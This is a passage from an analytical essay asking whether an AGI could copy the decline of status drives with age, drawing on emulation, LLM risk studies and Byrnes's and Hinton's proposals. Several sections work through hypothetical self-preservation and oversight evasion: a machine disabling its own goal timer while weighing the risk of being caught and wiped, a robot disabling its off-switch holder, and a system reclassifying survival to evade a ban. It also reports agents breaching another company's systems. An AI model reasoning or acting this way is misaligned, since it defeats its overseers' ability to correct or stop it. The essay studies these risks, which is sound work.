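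Freezing the circuit does have the advantage of preventing a relapse like that of the male mice that start killing pups again. If a programmer froze it while a male was caring for pups, the circuit would stay in that state. But programmers would have to choose the moment carefully, because males waver before they settle on care.

### Emulating a person at a chosen age

Emulation is the most direct way to inherit the decline. Engineers would scan one person's brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. Hanson calls the result an "em" and expects it to have the same mental habits as the person. Unlike the first two routes, emulation also copies the learning subsystem. An em of a 50-year-old man would therefore keep what he had learned about fights, work and family, along with any changes that age and fatherhood had made to his drives.

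Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to come from people at the peak of their careers. He expects later scans to come from young people who are better able to learn. He predicts that most ems will be close to their most productive age, which he puts at a subjective 50 or more. He also expects that as ems age, they will prefer peace to excitement, commit less crime, lie less and become more agreeable. He thinks an older population would be less inclined to war.

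The prediction about crime follows from strong evidence on people. But Hanson also predicts intense selection for ability and drive. He expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who would be about as elite as heads of state, billionaires and Olympic champions. They would tend to be workaholics who, like national leaders, had kept their ambition, and they would behave like people who gain and keep power. A society of such ems could have very little violence and much competition for rank.

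An em would not necessarily keep aging as a person does. Hanson expects its mind to become less flexible within a few subjective centuries, which he attributes to accumulated experience rather than a failing body. In his summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he says ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so 30 subjective years pass in 11 days.

Most ems would never get that far, because Hanson expects most of them to be short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. He also calculates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An employer with the right copies could therefore choose a worker's age each morning. A company that wanted a tireless salesman could start the same 28-year-old copy every day, so he would never age past 28. Judging by Hanson's forecast, employers would mostly choose older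 copies, but for their productivity, and calm would matter only if it made them work better.

An em would also have no testes, so its designers would have to decide what hormone signals to give its brain. Hanson thinks ems might suppress sexual desire, "as in eunuchs". Leaving out testosterone could reduce an em's interest in finding partners, but there is much less reason to expect that it would reduce the em's interest in rank.

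A copy of a father might keep the effects of fatherhood even though it could not raise his children. If the birth changed his habits or desires, as the lasting fall in unmarried fathers' arrests may suggest, a scan made afterwards would capture the change. But if fathers behave better only because a particular child depends on them, a copy might go back to behaving as he did before the birth once it realised that the original father or somebody else was looking after the child.

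### Learning from human text

A machine could also learn the decline from what people write about ageing, or from recordings of how people behave. We can test part of this idea on today's language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text by and about people of different ages. These models do not age, but they may have learned that a man of 50 takes fewer risks than a man of 20, and they might reproduce that difference when asked to play a man of either age.

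In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They gave the models descriptions of 400 invented people aged 20 to 60 and asked what kind of investor each person was. Llama classed 34 per cent of people in their twenties as risk-loving, compared with 12 per cent of people in their fifties. For OLMo, the figures were 44 and 22 per cent.

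The models then had to play each person and divide $10 between shares and government bonds. Llama put an average of $6.51 into shares when playing people in their twenties and $4.31 when playing people in their fifties, with most of the drop coming between the forties and fifties. OLMo's averages were $6.97 and $6.40.

The models could describe an older investor's caution, but they did not apply it in a harder task. They had to compare a gamble, such as a 30 per cent chance of $200 and a 70 per cent chance of $100, with a series of certain sums. Liu and colleagues used the answers to fit a standard theory of risky choice, in which a gain of *x* dollars has a subjective value of *x* to the power α. A higher α means a greater taste for gambling. Llama's α was 1.222 when it played people in their twenties and 1.215 when it played people in their fifties, and neither model's α differed significantly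 by age.

Even the easier results may reflect stereotypes. Llama classed 44 per cent of men but only 4 per cent of women as risk-loving. Another language model wrote the descriptions, so the older people's descriptions may have contained other hints of caution, such as a pension or a senior job. Both models tested are far weaker than current ones.

Newer studies do not show that stronger models reliably reproduce age differences. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked four models to judge portraits as a typical person in their twenties or sixties would. The instruction changed their accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate when playing someone in their sixties, whereas people become less accurate with age. This was a small pilot on perception, so it is only indirect evidence about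 risk.

Training data may explain some of the failures. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) reports that simulated elderly people behaved much like middle-aged ones, and that a simulated seven-year-old asked for coffee when tired. The paper suggests that internet users aged roughly 18 to 45 dominate the text models learn from. If so, a model might by default resemble a blend of people at different stages of the decline.

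*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) found that models given only people's basic characteristics missed the most common answers to a question about financial risk, while models also given some of each person's survey answers reproduced them. It also found that models correctly predicted that older people think themselves less likely to reach a given old age, so age was a better guide to beliefs about lifespan than to attitudes to risk.

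Prompting a model with a stage of life can have much the same effect as prompting it with an age. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined models' emotional responses to pictures. Asking a model to imagine being "a retired person", with no age given, changed its responses to individual pictures in much the same way as asking it to imagine being old (median correlation 0.75). Asking it to be "a cautious person" gave a weaker match (0.46). The word "retired" works a little like a cue, but it changes which kind of person the model imitates, whereas a cue in a mouse changes the animal's own drives.

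*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) supports this distinction with a game about a race to develop AI. People chose the unsafe option between 49 and 62 per cent of the time on average, whatever appetite for risk they had shown beforehand. Telling a model it had a certain attitude to risk could change its choices much more. The researchers concluded that such a label works as an instruction rather than like a stable human disposition. A model that is calm because its prompt describes a father of 50 could lose that calm as soon as somebody changed the prompt.

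Without such labels, models' attitudes to risk don't correspond to any human age. In the same game, the small model GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 per cent of the time, while Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 per cent of the time. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that models clustered in a narrow part of the human range, so the results depend a good deal on the task and the models chosen. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's later models took more risks in a gambling game than its earlier ones. Each version is a new system rather than an older version of the same individual, so this increase isn't a reversal of the decline with age.

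There is less evidence on status. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that copies of language models formed hierarchies only under specific conditions. When the weaker of two models received the higher status, each deferred to the other about 75 per cent of the time, and the status difference had no effect. Deference is a poor measure of how much a system wants rank, but these models showed no obvious striving that could decline.

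Programmers could instead train a machine only on the behaviour of people in their fifties. It would then copy many results of the decline, such as a preference for settling quarrels with words. But it might copy the behaviour without the reasons behind it, and it might need those reasons in a situation very different from that of a 50-year-old man.

### Leaving status drives out

Byrnes would rather leave status striving out of an AGI than copy its decline. He treats human social instincts as a starting point for designing a machine's motives, since they sometimes make people kind and honest. But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he warns against "slavishly copying" them. An AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour. He also considers some human drives undesirable, including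 teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking.

If this worked, there would be no status drive for a clock or a cue to reduce. The machine might still pursue rank when rank helped it do something else, as in the example of the extra computing time, but it could learn to stop when rank was no longer useful.

Byrnes traces much status-seeking to the same source as some of the motives he most wants to keep. He calls this source Approval Reward, a proposed innate reward that people get when somebody they like or admire feels good while thinking about them. Suppose a machine with this reward fixes a user's program, and the user is delighted. The machine gets a reward and may come to want things such as being useful, following the rules its users respect, or being admired. It can also get a weaker reward by imagining what users would think, and Byrnes believes that in people this develops into pride.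 A programmer cannot simply delete the wish for admiration, because no separate line of code produces it.

Byrnes could avoid the problem by leaving out Approval Reward, but he thinks the result would be worse. He would also give a machine Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding and their distress unpleasant. He argues that Sympathy Reward alone could produce a machine that strapped everybody to tables and gave them heroin. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this single-mindedness by making them proud of respecting other people's wishes and following social norms. Byrnes knows of no other way to get sincere honesty and helpfulness.

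All of this depends on an unproven theory of the brain. Byrnes inferred the circuit behind Approval Reward partly from general principles of neuroscience and partly from everyday behaviour, and he says many of his newer ideas greatly need scrutiny. If separate circuits produce status-seeking and pride, a programmer might be able to remove one circuit and keep the other.

On this theory, a drive for dominance is easier to leave out of an AGI than a drive for prestige. Byrnes thinks the "drive to feel feared" has its own circuits, and he sees no use for it in an AGI. He would also leave out what he calls Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights with enemies. In his model, this is the same mechanism as Approval Reward with its sign reversed, so a programmer could remove it by making the machine treat everybody as a friend. His one reservation is that a machine may need some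 capacity for spite, perhaps at a very low level or only during training, to understand spite in others.

If he is right, the machine would start with roughly the motivations many men end up with. It would lack the drives behind dominance, so it would have no early violent phase, but it would still have the part of status striving that seems to decline least.

That part could still be dangerous. Byrnes presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that a superintelligent machine that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. The optimist replies that pride does not always depend on what anybody thinks. People sometimes try to live up to a cartoon character, for example, and brainwashing would not help them do that. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive even when one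 side has nearly all the power, but would not develop automatically.

Byrnes proposes influencing what the machine takes pride in. A person might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire people who know about it. Byrnes expects the first path to give a machine "more of a conventional status drive", because it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He prefers the second. If a machine had an innate dislike of confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He calls such a machine a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". He says he expects the plan to fail, but the alternatives look worse to him.

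This plan resembles the move from dominance to prestige that may explain why men fight less as they age. In both cases the desire to be well thought of remains, but it attaches to something less harmful. Some writers, including Hanson, see the pursuit of prestige behind a very wide range of human behaviour. If they are right, a machine modelled on a truth-seeking person might seek the truth only while doing so impressed people. Byrnes thinks this theory explains less than its supporters believe.

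A programmer could keep Approval Reward and add a timer that weakened it, but on Byrnes's theory this would also weaken the reward for keeping to norms. If a weight *w* multiplied Approval Reward and fell from 1.0 to 0.4, the rewards for being admired and for keeping to a norm would both fall by 60 per cent. The machine might keep its old principles for a while out of habit, but new experience would reinforce them less. Men, by contrast, break fewer laws as they get older, while their desire for status falls only a little. A single weight cannot reproduce that pattern, so programmers would need to know what else changes in men, which researchers have not yet identified.

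Copying only an older man's caution would not be enough either. Byrnes points out that risk aversion is very different from niceness. A ruthless AGI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

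## Would the decline survive in an agent that can alter itself?

A copied decline in status striving might not last in a machine that could change its own code. If the machine wanted rank, knew that a timer would make it want rank less, and could easily switch the timer off, it would have a reason to do so. It would not have that reason if it didn't care about the distant future, welcomed the change, or had a design that made it indifferent to the change. Even if the timer ran as planned, the machine might keep wanting rank out of habit.

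### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their own goals unless their designers counteract this tendency. Bostrom (2012) explains in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has reason to do this because it is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later. The argument covers only final goals, meaning things the agent wants for their own sake. A man who wants admiration may happily give up boxing for politics, because he is still pursuing admiration by another method.

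The machine with the status timer starts at the setting for age 20. It can predict that once the timer reaches the setting for age 40, it will choose useful work over impressing people. By its present standards, that would be a waste of time. It therefore has the same kind of reason to disable the timer as to remove any other obstacle to being admired.

The argument assumes that the machine wants rank in later years as well as now, foresees what the timer will do, and judges those later years by what it wants today. It also assumes that the machine can reach the code, that the gain is worth the drawbacks and risk, and that no other goal outweighs its desire for rank. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises this last point about self-preservation, noting that something that helps with one goal may not help with an agent's goals as a whole. A machine that wanted rank but cared more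 about following its owners' instructions might leave the timer alone.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modelled an agent that can rewrite its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them) at every step. They proved that this ability is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a rewrite and scores the future with its current function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent has at least one best plan that leaves its goals alone. Everitt and colleagues showed that every best plan does so, apart from changes that make the future no worse by the agent's current goals.

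Their example of what can go wrong is a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. It then has no reason to play chess. A status-seeking machine of this kind wouldn't preserve its youthful drive either. It might raise the weight on status to 100, or give itself the maximum score for doing nothing.

Even an agent that meets the premises about foresight may have only a weak reason to protect its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased towards preserving its desires, but wouldn't necessarily do so. Agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Being a billionaire, for example, would help most people get what they want, but few try to become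 one because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail.

Sometimes an agent can best achieve a goal by changing it. Bostrom points out that when others can see an agent's goals, it may gain by adopting goals they trust. This exception matters more for status than for most goals, because people often think less of someone who obviously craves admiration. The machine might win more admiration by letting the timer run if customers could inspect its code. A machine that wanted to be feared would gain less from visibly becoming gentler.

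### An agent that discounts the future

An agent may also care too little about its distant motives to protect them. Suppose the machine spends 2,000 hours of each subjective year on either impressing people or useful work. At its starting setting, it values an hour of impressing people at 5 units and an hour of useful work at 3. If the timer makes it choose useful work between the settings for ages 40 and 50, it will lose 2 units an hour by its present standards, or 40,000 units over the decade. Suppose also that tampering with the timer carries a risk, such as its owners noticing and wiping it, that it counts as a loss of 10,000 units.

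Economists model impatience by multiplying a future gain or loss by a discount factor for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the loss counts as about 31,000 units today, so the machine tampers with the timer. With a factor of 0.9, the loss counts as only about 3,200 units, so the machine leaves the timer alone.

The impatient machine doesn't act later either, as the change gets closer, because by then the timer has weakened the desire that would make it act. At the setting for age 30, an hour of impressing people is worth 4 units instead of 5, and the machine values the coming loss at about 4,500. At 35 it values the loss at about 3,800. The figure never reaches 10,000, so the machine never tampers. If the weight had stayed at 1.0 and dropped suddenly at 40, then a year before the drop the same machine would have valued the loss at about 23,000 and switched the timer off. An impatient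 machine is therefore less likely to switch off a gradual decline than an abrupt one.

The proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* also covers impatience, so an agent that judges changes by its current goals won't choose to alter how it discounts the future. But programmers might not want to rely on this, because an impatient agent would also neglect the distant results of its other work.

### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

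Some philosophers think the argument for goal preservation fails even for a patient agent. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it does what the goal requires for as long as it has the goal, and after that the goal is no longer its own.

The LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* includes a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the paper, she can leave the button unpressed without being irrational at any time. A critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and her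 choice will prevent it.

The two sides seem to have different agents in mind, as another commenter showed with a pair of formulas. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and let *V*ₜ be the agent's values at that time. One agent tries to make

V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …

as large as possible, so it scores every future state by its values today. Another tries to maximise

V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …

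and so scores each state by whatever it values when that state arrives. The first has a reason to press the button. The second has no reason to keep its old goal, but it would like to swap it for something very easy, much like the chess program. So the critic is right about Marian if what she wants is a blue wall, and wrong if she only wants to avoid failing at her goals.

Southan argues only that dropping a goal is not irrational. He does not claim that a machine will do it, and he accepts that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals. A programmer therefore can't rely on the timing problem to protect the timer.

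### Agents that welcome the change, or don't mind it

Bostrom's own example of someone who accepts a change of goals is a person who decides to have a child. They may not particularly like children but expect to come to love this one for its own sake. Bostrom suggests they might want to become someone who cares about another person this way, or want a role in life that brings this change. Similarly, a young man who looks forward to fatherhood may not mind that he will care less about his rivals.

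A machine could have such a wish too. If it took pride in growing wiser, and thought wise machines don't chase admiration, it would have a reason to protect the timer. But the programmers would have to give it that wish as well as the timer, and the wish would have to be stronger than its desire for rank.

Programmers could instead try to make the machine indifferent to the change. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. One approach to corrigibility, utility indifference, adjusts the agent's utility function so that it expects to do equally well whether or not a particular change happens. In the example, the programmers would credit the patient machine with about 31,000 units if the timer ran out, which would exactly cancel the loss it expects. It would then have no reason to disable the timer or speed it up.

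The compensation is hard to get right and keep right. With too little, the machine would still gain from tampering, and with too much, it would try to bring the change forward. One participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that attempts to formalise agents that don't mind changes to their goals have so far been unsatisfying. Penalising every self-modification would be simpler, but Everitt and colleagues point out that some are useful, such as those that make a program faster, and that it may be hard to allow only these.

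A capable machine might also find a way around a ban. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes an AI that is forbidden to count its own survival as a reason for anything. The paper acknowledges that such a system might reclassify survival as "task continuity" or "resource availability" so that the ban would not apply. Similarly, a machine forbidden to protect its desire for status could reclassify doing so as protecting its customer relations. The paper leaves open whether its ban would hold as a system improved itself.

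### When learned desires outlast the reward

What a brain-like AGI wants can differ from what its reward function rewards, because it acts on habits and plans it has already learned, and turning down a reward doesn't directly change those. The examples so far have treated the two as the same.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, predicts that a desire will fade if the agent keeps acting on it and keeps learning. In a common method, the agent moves its estimate of an action's value a small step towards the reward it has just received:

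new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the machine expects 5 units of reward from an hour of impressing people, and the reward suddenly falls to 2. After one more hour, its estimate is 4.7, and after two it is 4.43. After 11 hours, the estimate drops below 3, the value of useful work, and the machine switches to that work.

The old estimate persists if the machine stops testing it. Suppose a machine has learned that backing down in an argument brings a painful loss of face. The timer later removes the pain, but the machine doesn't find out because it never backs down. Striving to avoid humiliation could therefore last much longer than striving for applause.

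Self-image is harder to predict. The pessimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that pride needs at least occasional real approval to survive, and points out that people without social contact or with unchecked power often become unstable. The optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. Even if human pride does need real approval, the optimist adds, programmers might be able to adjust whatever creates that need.

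Byrnes wants pride to last because he hopes to build a machine that takes pride in honesty. But if pride lasts, pride in being important would last too. If a machine saw itself as the cleverest adviser in the world, turning down its reward for approval might not change that self-image much.

Byrnes tentatively favours letting a machine keep learning from its rewards and trusting it to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. A machine that had learned to care about its standing could use the same foresight to preserve that concern, for example by avoiding experiences that would make it care less. Byrnes expects his plans to survive self-modification if they work at all, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

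### Men who take testosterone

Men can already reverse one bodily change that comes with age, the decline in testosterone, and attempts began before the hormone was discovered. Scientific American's *The Truth about Testosterone* reports that in 1889 the neurologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, aged 72, injected himself with crushed dog and guinea pig testicles.

Testosterone treatment is now common. Saxbe cites a New York Times Magazine report that American doctors issued 12 million testosterone prescriptions in 2025, many of them to young men without notably low levels. *Testosterone Prescribing Issues* (Terry, 2026), a training presentation for Alabama doctors, shows a consistent trend, with 7.3 million prescriptions in 2019 and more than 11 million in 2024. ClinCalc's *Testosterone* estimates 5.3 million prescriptions for only 1.3 million patients in 2023, or about four each. At that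 ratio, 12 million prescriptions would mean three million patients, but this is only a rough guess because the sources' totals differ so much.

The share of male patients in American health-system records with a testosterone prescription rose from 0.64 per cent in 2021 to 0.93 per cent in 2025, according to *After Nearly a Decade-Long Decrease, Testosterone Prescribing Rates Rising Again* (Bartelt and Cox, 2026). The table gives the 2025 figures by age, from the study and its summary by Epic Research.

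| Age | Male patients with a testosterone prescription |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.14% |
| 30–39 | 0.57% |
| 40–49 | 1.35% |
| 50–64 | 1.57% |
| 65–74 | 1.06% |
| 75 and over | 0.57% |

Use is therefore most common in late middle age but has grown quickly among somewhat younger people. *Cross-sectional analysis of national testosterone prescribing through prescription drug monitoring programs, 2018–2022* found that the number of users rose 58 per cent at ages 35 to 44, compared with 27 per cent overall. Health-system records probably miss many men who use online clinics. Michigan Public's *Who really needs testosterone?* describes a 2022 study in which a researcher posing as a patient with normal testosterone approached seven such clinics, and most were willing to prescribe it.

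Men who take testosterone mostly give reasons other than ambition. Fortune (2026) mentions energy, mood and appearance, and *Is there a 'low T' crisis?* (Singleton, 2025) reports that young men use testosterone for energy and muscle. In the Michigan Public article, one user told NPR that he started at about 45 because he was constantly exhausted and couldn't keep his weight down. Status may still play a part. In a 2026 poll cited in Scientific American's *Do you need to take testosterone?*, almost half of men said testosterone levels were a measure of masculinity, and a man who wants to look more masculine may care what other men think.

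American authorities have been making testosterone treatment easier to get. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made manufacturers warn of possible heart risks. It recently dropped that warning, after a trial in more than 5,000 men found no increase in heart attacks or strokes. As of August 2026, the FDA still approved testosterone only for men whose low levels had an identifiable medical cause, but it wanted to add men who had low libido and low levels from any cause. In July the Pentagon ordered testosterone screening for all military personnel aged 30 and over. *Testosterone testing the military* (Piatkowski, Cornell and Bonenti, 2026) objects that healthy men's levels normally fall with age, and that a single low reading is not enough for a diagnosis.

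Some men take testosterone to reverse a bodily change when they can, even though the treatment suppresses sperm production and can cause permanent infertility. A machine with access to its own timer might do the same. But these men are poor evidence for the goal-preservation argument, which concerns an agent that foresees a change in its goals and acts beforehand to prevent it. Most of them seem to want relief from tiredness or a better body now, not to protect the ambitions of their youth. More than 98 per cent of men aged 50 to 64 in the health-system records had no testosterone prescription, though cost and lack of interest in medicine could explain much of that.

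Testosterone treatment might not restore a man's ambition either, because the hormone's effect on competitiveness is doubtful. In a trial of men aged 65 and over with low testosterone, the treatment improved libido considerably but energy only a little. A machine that reset the weight on its status reward would change its motivation much more directly.

The Pentagon's order also points to a risk that doesn't depend on the machine's wishes. An employer who wanted a more driven worker could reset the timer himself, and a machine designed not to mind changes to its goals would let him.

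## Could an AGI be given a parent's motives from the start?

Programmers could try to give an AGI a parent's motives without first making it compete as young men do, because a machine's reward function can start at any setting. However, nobody has built a capable machine that cares for people as a parent does. Parents also compete on their children's behalf, so a machine with a parent's motives might still be dangerous to anyone it did not treat as its child.

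### Would a machine want to dominate anyone?

Some scientists think there would be no rivalry to remove, because a machine would not want power. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors win rank and reproduce, but it does not create a wish for rank, just as horns do not. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

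In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) similarly blamed fears of an AI takeover on "a parochial alpha-male psychology" and suggested that AI might develop "along female lines". He added in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals only because natural selection is competitive.

They are probably right that a machine can solve problems without wanting rank. But a brain-like AGI could still want rank if programmers copy human drives into it, which supports Byrnes's advice to leave status-seeking out. The biology is also more complicated than they suggest. Adult testosterone has at most a weak effect on men's competitiveness, and female phalaropes fight over mates while the males incubate the eggs.

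A machine might also seek power without any drive to dominate, because power helps with almost any goal. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an online argument in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this reply. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robot. The robot will press the button, because it expects a reward of 1 if it does and 0.99 if it doesn't.

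Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button gave others a 5 per cent chance of destroying the robot before it fetched the coffee, the robot's expected reward would be only 0.95, so it would not press the button. The threat of retaliation protects people from a weak robot, but a more capable one might reduce the risk to below 1 per cent.

LeCun answered that designers would be foolish not to build safeguards into the goal, just as carmakers would be foolish to leave out brakes. A large enough penalty for harming the person would stop this robot. Russell objected that companies already give powerful systems the wrong goals, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks after finding this a bad objective. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, thought the disagreement was about whether people could get a machine's goals right, and wasn't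 sure they could.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But a rival can always take status away, so a machine that wanted status would never finish its task and would always have a reason to seek power.

LeCun has not become more worried since then. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents of AI systems going rogue, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents did exactly what people had asked. If he is right, the incident also supports Russell's argument, since the agents broke into another company's systems without needing any wish to dominate it.

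### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, does expect machines to seek power. According to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thought that keeping them submissive would fail, because they would be much smarter than people and could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He proposed giving them "maternal instincts" instead, so that they would still care about people after becoming more powerful.

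Hinton could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". Instinct and social pressure make her respond to the baby, even though it cannot force her to. He expected most caring machines to keep this instinct because they would not want people to die. If so, goal preservation would benefit people, but the machines would also preserve any mistakes their designers had made in the instinct.

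The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants". According to TechCentral.ie, he explained that you can fire an assistant but not your mother. Being unable to fire an AI is a serious drawback if it turns out badly.

Hinton said he did not know how to build such a machine. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes a November 2025 interview in which he answered "Not really" when asked whether work on the idea had begun. In mid-2026, he thought almost everyone was pursuing intelligence and few were trying to make machines care, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. He compared the race between AI companies to the competition between bands of apes that made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. As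 well as proposing maternal instincts for AI, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain it, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. LeCun would hardwire AI systems to pursue only goals people give them, within guardrails. He considers empathy and submission to humans the two most important guardrails. The proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, because Hinton thinks submission will fail, and a caring mother often refuses what her child asks for.

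Other critics rejected the comparison with a family. Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs, told CNN that the comparison was "the wrong way to frame it" and that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that researchers working on language models are not creating beings, only "interactive fiction" that predicts how real beings talk. This objection is weaker against a brain-like AGI, which would have rewards of its own.

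The writer at TechCentral.ie called the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The evidence on fathers supports that criticism. Male mice have a circuit for care, and Aka fathers hold their infants a great deal, so a designer looking for a biological model could study fathers just as well.

### Attempts to build care

Balogh made the most direct technical attempt, but argued that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother. In a small simulated world, a "mother" network raises a "child" network. When people get thirsty and ask for water, the child must bring it within two steps. The child can also earn rewards from its own task, much as a real child might prefer to keep playing a video game.

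The child's design has three parts. The first is a fixed list of grades for what happens to other people: 1 if they come to no harm, 0.2 if water arrives too late, and 0 if the child poisons them. The second learns to score each action by the harm it could lead to, and the mother trains it by judging the child's proposals. The third pursues the child's own reward, but can choose only among actions that score at least 0.5. If no action scores that high, it must choose from the highest-scoring ones.

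Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left. If it does its own task first, nobody is harmed immediately, but it will not have time to fetch clean water and serve it. That choice scores 0.2, so the child must swap the water at once.

Balogh proved that some softer safeguards fail when the child's own reward grows large enough. In an invented example, a machine multiplies the value of each action by its score. Bringing water is worth 3 × 1 = 3, while ignoring the request to earn a reward of *r* is worth 0.2*r*, so the machine ignores the person once *r* exceeds 15. A fixed penalty has the same weakness unless *r* is limited. A ban on low-scoring actions works however large *r* becomes.

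In one experiment, networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes and completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. But this world is tiny, with 27 kinds of situation for the networks that bring water, and the guarantees cover only the worlds Balogh specified. Balogh also did not test a child more capable than its mother, or show that a child would choose to keep its safeguards, which Hinton's argument needs.

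The result is also closer to LeCun's guardrails than to maternal instincts. The child brings water because the ban forbids it to ignore the request, and its own reward determines how it chooses among the actions the ban allows. A machine with a mother's motives would bring water because it wanted the person to have it.

Balogh also proved that a learner whose goals and inputs don't include what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour regardless of what harms them. Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. Balogh's result suggests that it doesn't bring care for others either, so designers have to add it.

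### What parents do

Parents favour their own children. This is usually harmless when each child has parents and no parent is very powerful. A superintelligent machine that favoured one family, company or country in the same way could do everyone else great harm.

Parents also compete on their children's behalf, as women did in the experiments that Buser reviewed. Care could therefore make a machine more competitive even if its drive for status were weak. Suppose winning a contest brings a machine 4 units of status reward, multiplied by a status weight *w*, and brings the person it looks after 1 unit of benefit, multiplied by a care weight *c*. The machine values winning at

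4*w* + *c*

Winning is worth 4 with a young man's settings (*w* = 1, *c* = 0) and 4.6 with a parent's (*w* = 0.4, *c* = 3). The machine's rivals would be no safer, even though its status drive had fallen by 60 per cent.

Parents also overrule their children. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. Hinton's example therefore shows that a weak being can get a strong one to look after it, but not that it can make the strong one obey. Li's concern about agency is strongest here, because adults would have to accept having as little control over their own lives as a baby has.

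*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison between training AI and raising a child, in which the machine later becomes the caretaker. It also describes the writer Brian Christian's worry that such a machine might spoil people and make them passive. Human caregiving should produce people who can care for others and take part in life themselves, so good parents eventually step back. But people might never catch up with a superintelligence the way children catch up with their parents. A machine that waited for people to become as capable as itself might therefore never step back, so its designers would have to design it to respect adults' choices from the beginning.

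### Who is the child?

Hinton wants the machine to treat all of humanity as its child, but parental instincts respond to particular cues, which can pick out the wrong targets. A male mouse in the right state cares for any pup he meets. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that people have inborn ways of recognising one another, including by faces, gait, speech sounds and soft touch. A machine that relied on the same cues might be indifferent to people it failed to recognise, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

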